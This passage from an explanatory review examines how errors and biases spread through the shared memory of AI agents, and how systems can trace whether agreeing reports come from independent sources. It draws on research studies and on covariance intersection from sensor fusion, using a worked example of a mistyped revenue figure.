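*Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) tested whether a bias in one agent's stored work affects a later agent. The first agent wrote four candidate answers to each of 20 open-ended questions. An evaluator chose the best, either fairly or with extra credit for length, and the chosen answers went into a fair store or a biased one. A second agent, which was not rewarded for length, then retrieved answers from one of the stores while working on its own questions.

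Liu scored the second agent's answers and compared the scores under the two stores using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change that would turn one set of scores into the other. With an older DeepSeek model, the distance was 13.18 when the stored answers were kept intact and 2.03 when a language model condensed them first. Summaries remove this bias because they shorten long answers. A wrong revenue figure would be more likely to remain in the summary, because a good summary keeps the important numbers.

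The bias could have spread through what the stored answers contained or through which answers the system retrieved. Liu isolated the effect of content by giving the agent biased answers at random instead of by relevance, and the effect of retrieval by keeping the normal search but having a model rewrite the answers to remove the bias. Liu writes in the introduction that content dominates, but describes the two effects as comparable in the results. Only about a tenth of the total effect remained after the rewriting, which supports the claim in the introduction.

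In a further test, Liu varied the share of biased answers in the store.

| Biased answers in the store | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the fair store | 1.2 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 7.9 | 9.7 |

Liu reports finding no safe level of contamination. The steady rise is good evidence that the effect grows with the number of biased memories, but the value at 20 per cent is weak evidence on its own. A distance can't be negative, so chance differences between two small sets of answers will usually make it greater than zero.

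The effect was zero with two other models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Liu ran the Sonnet test only once. A preference for phrases such as "studies show" did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs. However, on the open-ended questions, candidate answers received similar scores with or without such phrases, so the evaluator may have passed on little bias.

Liu suggests that newer models may give more weight to their instructions than to retrieved examples. This would help against a bias in style, but the results don't show that these models would reject a false fact. An agent can ignore the length of an example answer and still have no reason to doubt the revenue figure in it.

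### Errors that stay out of sight

*When Errors Become Memories* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks factual errors through 144 conversations, each 15 turns long, between an assistant and a simulated user. At the third turn, the researchers prepared two versions of the assistant's reply, identical except that one contained an error. They independently varied which version went into the assistant's memory and which went to the simulated user. Comparing the four combinations showed how much of the later harm came through memory and how much through the user's follow-up questions.

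The assistant ran on one of two small models and rewrote its memory after every turn. One turn after the error, its ordinary replies repeated the false statement more often than in error-free conversations, by 58 percentage points with one model and 64 with the other. After 12 turns, the differences had fallen to 4 and 7 points.

The error lasted longer in memory than in ordinary replies. When the researchers asked about the relevant fact directly, the error's effect on the answers faded more slowly. Ordinary replies may improve only because the conversation moves on to other subjects. In the revenue example, agents that write about the company's staff or products have no reason to repeat the 480 million figure, so their work looks sound until somebody asks about revenue and the figure comes back.

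The error gradually dropped out when the assistant kept rewriting a single summary, but it stayed when the assistant saved each turn as a separate entry. So the complete history that helps people trace a mistake also keeps the mistake available, unless the system marks it as withdrawn.

Xiao and colleagues then tested repairs by restoring parts of the conversation to their error-free state. Restoring only the dialogue removed 27.5 per cent of the remaining effect, restoring only the memory removed 70.2 per cent, and restoring both removed 98.3 per cent. Correcting a team's store may likewise not be enough if some agents still have the old figure in their contexts and can write it back.

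The researchers could restore the correct state because they had a parallel conversation without the error. A real system would have to find the error first. They also kept only conversations in which the error had reached memory, so the study shows how long stored errors last but not how often agents store them.

### Copies that crowd out a correction

An old claim can also become more prominent if agents save it again each time they use it. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, tested this with 190 questions and four memory systems. For each question, they stored a wrong answer taken from a different question. They then gave the memory one of three histories, added a verified correction and asked the question.

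The table shows the old claim's exposure, which is its share of the retrieved entries, weighted toward those near the top of the list. Ranges cover the four memory systems.

| History before the correction | Exposure before the correction | Right answers afterwards | Answers that repeated the old claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored once | 0.39–0.40 | 98.4% | 0% |
| Stored once, then read six times | 0.39–0.40 | 98.4% | 0% |
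| Read six times, with a reworded copy saved each time | 0.93 | 64.2–68.4% | 19.5–23.2% |

The copies did harm even though they contained no new evidence, while reading alone did none. The correction was in the store, but the copies could take its place among the few entries that fit in the agent's context.

After the correction, the researchers ran 30 queries that wrote nothing to memory. In three of the systems, the old claim's exposure was 0.66 at the first query and 0.65 at the last. A list of five entries, with the correction at the top and exact copies of the old claim in the other four places, would also give an exposure of 0.66. An agent reading such a list sees four entries against one, even though all four come from the same source.

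As a remedy, Li and colleagues let each original source supply only one entry, withhold claims that a verified correction has replaced, and tell the model to prefer the correction. This raised average accuracy across the histories with repeated reading and with copying from 82.5 to 92.0 per cent with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 78.2 to 91.6 per cent with Kimi K2.6.

A system that withholds doubtful claims needs something better to replace them. With DeepSeek, the first two steps alone left accuracy at 63.7 per cent, lower than with no remedy, because the agent often had nothing to use in place of the old claim. Adding the verified correction raised accuracy to 91.2 per cent. In a test where the correction was missing or unreliable, the full remedy reduced accuracy from 37.8 to 21.2 per cent.

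The benchmark also made the remedy easier to apply by recording which entries shared a source. It required the agent to save a copy after each of the six readings, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly copies build up in ordinary use.

### From one agent to several

Li et al. and Xiao et al. each studied one agent with its own memory. Liu had one agent write and a later agent read what it wrote. None of these experiments had several agents writing to the same lasting store.

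The mechanism should carry over to teams, since an agent that retrieves an entry reads the same text whoever wrote it. Several agents could also copy an error faster. If A, B and D each save a paraphrase of the revenue figure after using it, two rounds of work create as many copies as six readings by one agent. But a team may include an agent with contrary evidence, such as C with its quarterly statements. The single-agent results are therefore a better guide to how stored errors persist than to how often a team would catch them.

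Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested teams of agents that had no lasting store. They planted false information either in the input that all the agents shared or in the input of one agent. On questions that required facts from several documents, an error in the shared input lowered average accuracy across six team designs by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. An error in one agent's input lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. A false entry in a store that every agent reads resembles an error in the shared input, so it could do much more harm than the same entry in a private memory.

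Their benchmark, ErrPropBench-10, contains 1,500 questions from ten sources and subject areas, including photosynthesis and blockchain. The researchers run each task with and without a planted error and measure how much the error changes each agent's input and output. They then combine these local effects along the path the messages take. In the simplest case, if two agents in a row each halve an error's effect, a quarter of it remains.

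The method is good at predicting which setups an error will affect most. In the main tests on HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, the correlation between the predicted and measured rankings averaged 0.84, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.47 when the final effect was predicted directly from the initial error. The method predicts the size of the effect less well, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct prediction. Across the benchmark's ten areas, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. A designer could use these predictions to choose between two designs, but not to estimate how many wrong answers to expect, because the method predicts changes in the text rather than the chance of failure.

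Yu and colleagues also used a version of the method to find an agent they had deliberately disabled. It succeeded in 77 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent for comparing how much each agent's own output had changed. In the revenue example, E's forecast is further from the truth than A's entry, but A's entry contains the mistake to repair.

### Changing an answer and putting it right

To correct a wrong answer it receives, an agent has to abandon that answer and then produce the right one. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) measured these two steps separately in *Detection Without Correction*. They tested five models on mathematics and science questions, both in debates among three agents and with a single agent reviewing its own answer. The agents had no stored memory, so they worked from answers given earlier in the same run.

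The paper counts every changed answer as a "detection", even if the earlier answer was right. In debates, agents changed 1.3 to 21.0 per cent of their answers from one round to the next. Across debates and self-reviews, 53 to 94 per cent of the changed answers were wrong. The table shows four of the debates.

| Model and questions | Answers changed | Changed answers that were wrong | Accuracy, first and last round |
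|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, school mathematics | 11.9% | 93.7% | 42.0%, 33.0% |
| GPT-4.1, competition mathematics | 21.0% | 84.2% | 36.7%, 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1, graduate-level science | 8.4% | 66.9% | 66.4%, 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, graduate-level science | 1.7% | 53.5% | 68.6%, 74.1% |

Accuracy improves when more answers change from wrong to right than from right to wrong. This can happen even if most changes produce wrong answers, because replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy the same. GPT-4.1 improved by 8.5 points on competition mathematics although 84 per cent of its changes ended in a wrong answer. This contradicts Nilayam and colleagues' argument that more agents or rounds can't improve accuracy as long as most changes produce wrong answers.

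According to the paper, fewer than 2 per cent of changes started from a right answer. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-4.1's review of its own answers to the science questions. The model changed 21.7 per cent of them, and about a third of the new answers were right. If nearly all the changes had started from wrong answers, accuracy should have risen by about seven points, but it fell from 66.5 to 64.5 per cent. Unless unreadable answers explain the difference, the model corrected about 22 per cent of its wrong answers and replaced about 14 per cent of its right answers with wrong ones.

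These agents had no new evidence when they reconsidered. Likewise, an agent that doubts a stored figure of 480 million can only guess at a replacement unless it has the quarterly statements.

### Keeping records or keeping rules

Agents often store lessons as well as facts. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared memory stores that kept full records of earlier runs with stores that kept rules the agent had inferred from them. Single agents practised household tasks, online shopping and science experiments in text simulations, then attempted new tasks. The table averages scores across three models and the three kinds of task. The figure for agents without memory is calculated from the published scores.

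| What the agent kept from earlier tasks | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Rules | 49.0% |
| Records and rules | 49.3% |
| Records | 53.5% |
| Records, from which it could write temporary rules for each task | 59.9% |

Every kind of memory was better than none on average, so the paper's title overstates the result. But adding permanent rules to the records made agents less successful. In four direct tests, agents that discarded their rules after each task did 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points better than agents that stored them.

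Wang and colleagues suggest that a faulty rule can reproduce itself. An agent follows the rule, the system records what the agent did, and the agent later infers the same rule from that record. Deleting the original rule would not stop this. The researchers flagged a rule as possibly harmful if agents did worse when they retrieved it. In most of six settings, rules with flagged ancestors were more likely to be flagged themselves. This is only an association, because agents could also do worse with a rule if they retrieved it mainly for difficult tasks.

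In the revenue example, the records would include the filing and the quarterly statements, and an agent might infer the rule "take revenue from the annual filing". An agent with only that rule will use the filing every time, while one with the records can compare the documents again.

Keeping both records and rules worked best in one of the nine combinations. On the science experiments, the strongest model, Gemma 4 31B, succeeded in 56.3 per cent of tasks with both, compared with 54.1 per cent with temporary rules and 51.7 per cent with records alone. The lead over temporary rules was smaller than the variation between runs. On the shopping tasks, the same model also did better with both than with records alone (51.3 against 48.0 per cent), though temporary rules worked better still. A stronger model may infer better rules, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

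Correct rules can help agents. On 30 tasks that involved using apps, agents succeeded 23 per cent of the time without rules, 40 per cent with correct rules and 20 per cent with incorrect ones. Having another model screen rules before they were stored had mixed results. It raised success on the shopping tasks from 38.7 to 46.0 per cent for agents that kept only rules. But permanently adding the screened rules to the design with temporary rules reduced its success from 56.0 to 44.0 per cent.

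### Whether corrections last as long as errors

A store preserves corrections as well as mistakes. If isolated agent C works out that revenue was 420 million but does not share the answer, the next agent to open the filing will repeat the old mistake. In the memory echo experiment, a single verified correction was enough for 98.4 per cent accuracy when the store held only one copy of the old claim.

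A simple calculation shows when a store that readers can edit will improve. Suppose each reader repairs a wrong entry with probability *c* and spoils a right one with probability *d*. If a share *w* of entries is wrong, repairs and damage balance when *cw* = *d*(1 − *w*). After many readers, the share of wrong entries therefore approaches

*d* / (*c* + *d*).

| Wrong entries repaired per reading | Right entries spoiled per reading | Wrong entries in the long run |
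|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 1% | 16.7% |
| 22% | 14% | 39% |

If 10 per cent of the original entries are wrong, later readers improve the store only if they are more than nine times as likely to repair a wrong entry as to spoil a right one. The last row uses the rates estimated above for GPT-4.1's self-review. Before review, 33.5 per cent of those answers were wrong, and repeated reviews at the same rates would raise that share.

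The calculation assumes that each fact has one entry. When there are several copies, the version that agents save more often has an advantage, and agents have usually had more time to copy a mistake than its correction. The calculation also treats all readers alike, although an agent with the original documents should repair more errors and cause less damage than one that has only the entry.

Designers can reduce the damage by requiring new evidence before an agent may change an entry. But the rule would protect mistakes as well as corrections. C could meet the requirement with the quarterly statements, while an agent that only found 480 million implausible would have to leave the figure in place.

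## Whether agreement can be traced to separate sources

Requiring new evidence before an agent changes a shared entry works only if the system can recognize new evidence. In the revenue example, B's article gives the same 480 million as A's entry because the journalist copied the filing. If the journalist had got the figure from the company's auditors instead, B's report could have been identical. The system has to tell these two cases apart to count the auditors as a second source and the copied filing as a repetition.

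### Two matching reports

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* contains a short proof that reports alone may not be enough to trace agreement to separate sources. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, each report is right 70 per cent of the time, and two reports both answer yes.

If the second report is a copy of the first, it adds nothing, and confidence in yes should stay at 70 per cent. If the two agents worked independently, they are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. They agree, so one of these must have happened, and confidence should rise to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84.5 per cent. For reports with reliability *p*, the two correct values are *p* and

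*p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²).

A rule that uses only the reports has the same input whether a report is a copy or independent, so it must give the same confidence either way. The best compromise is halfway, at about 77.2 per cent, which is 7.2 points too high for a copy and 7.2 points too low for an independent report. Choosing at random between the two values does no better on average. The proof already assumes that the rule is given the reliability of each report.

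A rule could still be right on average if it accounted for how often agents copy. Suppose half of all pairs are copies. Copies always agree, while independent reports agree 58 per cent of the time, so about 63 per cent of the agreeing pairs are copies. A confidence of 75.3 per cent would then be right on average for agreeing pairs, but too high for every copied pair and too low for every independent one.

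A longer history of answers also helps show whether agents are independent. Two independent agents with this reliability should disagree on 42 per cent of questions. If they agree on 20 questions in a row, they are probably copying or making the same errors. But their history can't show whether they used the same document for the current question.

Bara proposes that a report should count as new evidence only if it adds information about the answer that earlier reports don't contain. He calls a report that adds none an "epistemic Sybil", after attacks in which one participant in a network pretends to be many. Reports that derive only from one document can't contain more information about the answer than the document does, as in his numerical model.

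### Similar wording and shared origins

Some systems try to remove repetition by comparing the wording of reports. Bara tested this with his memos about invented companies. For each of 200 companies, four reports came either from one memo or from four separate ones. Software then replaced the explanation in each report with a stock text but left the revenue estimate unchanged. The four texts resembled one another in half the conditions and differed in the rest. A deduplication program then grouped texts with similar meanings and treated each group as one source.

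Changing the wording raised the average number of sources the program inferred by 1.425. Increasing the true number of sources from one to four raised it by only 0.040, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The program merged 62.2 per cent of the pairs from different memos when the texts were similar, and separated 84.6 per cent of the pairs from the same memo when the texts differed. No other similarity threshold would have kept both error rates below 84.6 per cent.

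However, the design almost guaranteed that ancestry would have only a small effect. The software that supplied the stock texts never read the agents' estimates or explanations, so the texts contained no details that could identify a memo. Bara chose this method because, in a pilot, asking the agents to write differently had also changed how accurately they read the memos. He describes the experiment as a stress test and doesn't claim that every comparison of wording must fail this way.

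Real reports often contain better clues, such as an unusual phrase or a shared mistake. Two people who look up a company's revenue separately will rarely make the same typing error, so a matching error suggests copying. Matching correct figures are much weaker evidence of copying, since careful agents should agree on them anyway. But an agent can use this clue only if it knows which figure is wrong, which is usually what it is trying to find out.

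### Claims with separate roots

Another approach is to record where each report came from. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a rule for assistants that keep long-term memories. The system follows each entry's links back to its roots, which are the original documents or observations. Two entries count as independent only if each has at least one recognized root and they share no root.

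| Pair of entries | Recorded roots | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A's and B's figures, with the link from article to filing recorded | Filing; filing | Not independent |
| A's and B's figures, with that link missing | Filing; article | Independent, wrongly |
| A's figure and an entry without a source | Filing; none | Not independent |
| One report from the filing and an interview, another from the filing and tax records | Filing and interview; filing and tax records | Not independent |

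Under this strict rule, the two reports in the last row can't corroborate each other because they share a filing, even though the interview and the tax records may be separate evidence.

A claim can have several roots without having been confirmed several times. C needs all four quarterly statements to calculate its total of 420 million. A system that counted documents would count this one calculation as four confirmations.

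He and Yu tested their design on 24 cases they wrote by hand. The correct response was to withhold or qualify a claim in 19 cases and to state it in the other five. Where a case needed corroboration, the policy required two independent roots. The system handled all 24 correctly, including three in which apparently separate records shared a root. A simpler rule based on source labels let through 18 of the 19 unsafe claims. In another case, a claim was still supported after one of its sources became invalid, because two others remained.

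These results show that the program follows its own rules. The test used no language model, the researchers supplied the lists of roots, and the program did not trace complete chains of links. The test therefore does not show whether agents would record their sources well enough for the rule to work.

### PACT's counting rule

The disjoint-root rule gives a yes-or-no answer. *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PACT, a method designed for robots that work near people. PACT instead calculates how much support remains after accounting for shared sources. Such a robot may send one camera image to a model several times with different prompts, but matching answers are still based on the same image.

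PACT works in four steps:

1. Each output gives every possible answer some amount of support.
2. Outputs that share a recorded source go into one group. If the first shares a source with the second and the second with the third, all three go together.
3. Within a group, PACT keeps the smallest amount of support that any member gives to each answer.
4. It adds these amounts across the groups.

Suppose agents A, B and C give the following support to the two revenue figures.

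| | 480 million | 420 million |
|---|---|---|
| A, from the filing | 4 | 1 |
| B, from the article based on the filing | 3 | 2 |
| C, from the quarterly statements | 1 | 4 |
| Simple total | 8 | 7 |
| Smallest support from A and B | 3 | 1 |
| PACT total | 4 | 5 |

The simple total is higher for 480 million, while the PACT total is higher for 420 million. Ten more copies of A's report would raise the simple total for 480 million to 48 but leave its PACT total at 4.

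Jin and colleagues require that an output on its own keep all its support, and that adding an output to a group never increase the group's support. They prove that taking the minimum preserves the most support under these conditions. Taking the maximum would also ignore exact copies, but it could let a slightly different reading of the same image add support.

In a simulation of a robot handing over objects, the researchers duplicated each source in turn until there were eight copies. The result never changed when the copies stayed in their original group. When the records wrongly listed them as separate sources, the robot's chosen action changed in 32.3 per cent of comparisons.

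The drawback of this protection is that PACT gives no credit for a useful second reading, even one that corrects the first agent's misreading. Jin and colleagues accept this because they intend the rule as a way of accounting for evidence, not as the most accurate way to predict.

The simulation also tested errors in the records. When half the records wrongly separated sources that belonged together, the robot approved a wrong action in 4.9 per cent of all cases. It did so in 1.1 per cent when half the records wrongly merged separate sources, and in 8.8 per cent when the system ignored provenance. Wrongly merging sources was safer than wrongly separating them in this simulation, but it can also discard useful evidence. On a handwriting test with six sources of information about each sample, treating all six as one source reduced a model's accuracy by 62.6 percentage points.

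PACT's way of counting agreement made little difference in a test with recorded robot tasks. With a larger model, PACT approved 47 actions that matched the dataset's reference, compared with 48 when every output was counted separately. With a smaller model, the totals were 43 and 42. Neither method approved a wrong action in 720 queries per model, probably because other checks, such as whether the robot had the right target, had already excluded the mistakes.

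### Whether agents use source labels

PACT leaves the counting to software, whereas *GraphEcho* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can avoid counting the same evidence more than once on their own. The researchers wrote 800 fictional claims, 200 of them for the final test, and arranged the evidence as a network of linked entries. An agent could reach the same experimental result by several routes, for example through a table or a written conclusion.

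In the first test, the models read the evidence and stated how probable each claim was. The wording was the same whether five routes led to one study or five studies.

| Model | One source, one route | One source, five routes | Five sources, five routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.2% | 71.7% | 79.6% |

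A model that counted evidence properly would give the same probability in the first two columns and a higher one in the third. Qwen3-4B treated repetition almost like new evidence, and Qwen3-1.7B hardly responded to either. The other two models became less confident when a source was repeated and more confident when the sources were separate. The number of sources a model reported did not reliably predict its confidence. For example, Qwen3-8B reported five sources when there was only one, but did not become more confident.

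Repetition had a different effect when the evidence conflicted. When one source supported a claim and another contradicted it, the right verdict was "mixed". Adding four more routes to the supporting source raised Qwen3-1.7B's rate of "supported" verdicts by 69.4 percentage points. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini did not change their verdicts, but the probability they assigned to the claim rose by about five points.

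In the second test, the agents chose which entries to open, with a limit of six moves. When the supporting source had extra routes, all four models spent a larger share of their moves on sources they had already seen. The increase ranged from 5.8 to 38.8 percentage points. Wang and colleagues then tried several remedies with Qwen3-4B.

| Remedy | Right verdicts | Moves that repeated a source | Sources reached |
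|---|---|---|---|
| None, with source entries visible | 43.1% | 40.5% | 90.2% |
| Source identifiers | 42.5% | 42.0% | 87.7% |
| Identifiers and an instruction to count separate sources | 42.1% | 41.7% | 86.9% |
| Software that groups routes by source | 83.3% | 0% | 95.9% |
| Training to seek separate sources | 87.1% | 4.2% | 80.5% |

Source labels alone did not help, even with instructions to use them. Grouping the routes in software nearly doubled accuracy. But the benchmark defined the right verdict as the one most of the separate sources supported, so grouping the routes was already much of the task.

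The trained model repeated itself less but also stopped too soon. When five sources supported a claim and one opposed it, the model reached only about a third of the sources. An agent that has seen one source on each side can't tell whether the evidence is balanced or four more supporting sources remain.

Neither successful remedy improved accuracy on 188 real scientific claims. The trained model was right 3.6 percentage points less often than the untrained model with identifiers. The published differences imply that software grouping was about 17 points less accurate than the untrained model with identifiers. But each test involved only one source document, so the results don't show how either remedy would work with several real studies.

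### What source records leave out

Two documents with separate recorded sources can still contain the same error, as when the company's filing and quarterly statements both derive from the same faulty ledgers. Bara also mentions datasets that sample the same population and sensors that share environmental noise. A recorded link can show that two reports are related, but the absence of one doesn't prove that they are independent.

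When records are missing, designers might use each model's developer or family instead. Jin and colleagues tested this with eight models that interpret images. They ranked all 105 ways of dividing the models into pairs by how much more strongly errors were associated within pairs than between them. The division into four family pairs ranked only seventh.

Models also bring knowledge from their training. Suppose an agent paraphrasing the company's filing remembers the true revenue and changes the filing's 480 million to 420 million. The record will list the filing as the only source, although the correction came from the model's training. Two agents with separate documents may also rely on the same false memory. Bara's use of invented companies ruled this out, but this is rarely possible in real work.

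The records can be false as well. An agent may cite a document that it never opened or leave out one that it used. A digital signature can prove who submitted a record, but He and Yu stress that it doesn't prove that the contents are true or that the source is independent. Some sources must also remain confidential. For these, Bara suggests cryptographic proofs that would show that two lists of sources don't overlap without revealing the lists, but he leaves the design to future work.

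A shared root doesn't make two reports redundant either. Suppose the filing contains both the mistyped annual total and a correct table of quarterly revenue. One agent reports the annual total as 480 million, while another adds up the quarterly figures and reports 420 million. Both reports come from the same filing, but together they expose the typing error. The disjoint-root rule would treat the reports as dependent, so the system must still compare their contents.

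Recording each table as a separate root would avoid this problem but create another. If the whole filing was based on faulty ledgers, two tables that agreed would look like independent confirmation. The right level of detail depends on which errors the system is meant to catch. Comparing separate tables can catch typing errors, but catching faulty ledgers requires evidence from outside the company's accounts.

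### Double counting in sensor networks

Engineers who combine measurements from many sensors have faced the same problem. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) compares two designs. In a central network, every sensor sends its measurements to one station, which generally produces better estimates. In a distributed network, sensors calculate their own estimates and exchange them with their neighbours, which is more robust and easier to expand. But a sensor's measurement can then return to it as part of a neighbour's estimate, which engineers call "data incest".

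Suppose sensor A measures a distance as 10 metres and sensor B as 16, and their errors are independent, each with a variance of 4. Engineers weight independent estimates by their precision (1/variance) and add the precisions. B combines the two readings to get 13 metres with a precision of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, or a variance of 2.

B sends this estimate to A, which wrongly treats it as new evidence and combines it with its own reading. The result is 12 metres with a claimed variance of 1.33. A's reading now has twice the weight of B's. The claimed variance has fallen by a third, but the true variance has risen to 2.22, because the two readings are equally good and should have equal weight.

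Agents that share notes can mistake a repeated claim for independent confirmation. Suppose agent A writes that revenue was 480 million and agent B includes the figure in a summary. If A then takes the summary as confirmation, it is checking the figure against its own entry.

If sensor A knows that B's estimate already includes A's reading, it can subtract its own contribution and recover B's 16 metres. This requires a record of what each estimate contains. According to *Low-Dimensional Topology of Information Fusion* (2014), sensors in large and complex networks generally cannot calculate how all their estimates depend on one another.

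### Covariance intersection

Julier and Uhlmann published a cautious alternative in 1997, called covariance intersection. It combines two estimates without knowing how their errors are related. For a single quantity with variances *v*₁ and *v*₂, the combined variance *v* satisfies

1/*v* = *w*/*v*₁ + (1 − *w*)/*v*₂,

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. Ordinary combination gives both estimates full weight. Here the weights add up to 1, so two copies of an estimate count only once.

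If both variances are 4, the combined variance is 4 whatever the weight. The table shows the result for a simple average of the two readings.

| Method | Claimed variance | True variance if errors are independent | True variance if errors are identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume independence | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Covariance intersection | 4 | 2 | 4 |

If the errors have correlation *r*, the average has a true variance of 2(1 + *r*), which can't exceed 4, so covariance intersection may understate the precision but never overstates it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the general guarantee for any true correlation. Similar weighting would leave confidence in the two matching reports at 70 per cent, which is right for copies but too cautious for independent reports.

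When the method combines two estimates of a single quantity, it gets the smallest variance by putting all the weight on the more certain one. With variances of 4 and 9, for example, that means giving the first estimate all the weight. *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) points out that the method may then ignore useful information in the second.

Covariance intersection can improve on either estimate alone when each is more precise in a different direction. Suppose sensor A locates an object with a variance of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, while sensor B has the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in each direction, so the sum of the variances falls from 10 for either sensor alone to 3.6. Assuming independence would give 0.9 in each direction. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026)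 describes such a gap as the precision lost by not knowing the correlation.

Partial records can reduce this loss of precision. Suppose the error in each of the two readings with variance 4 has two parts, each with variance 2: one that may come from a shared cause and one known to be independent. Averaging the readings reduces the independent part to 1 but may leave the shared part at 2, so the system can safely claim a variance of 3 instead of 4. Ajgl and Straka (2024), in *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, describe methods for completely unknown correlations as mature and methods for partial knowledge as an active area of research. Bara suggests that provenance records could supply this partial knowledge for AI agents.

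The guarantee also requires a realistic measure of uncertainty for each estimate. Engineers can test sensors' error rates, but an agent that reads a revenue figure in an official filing may give it a very small margin of error. If A reports 480 million with a smaller margin than C gives for 420 million, covariance intersection will keep A's figure and ignore C's.
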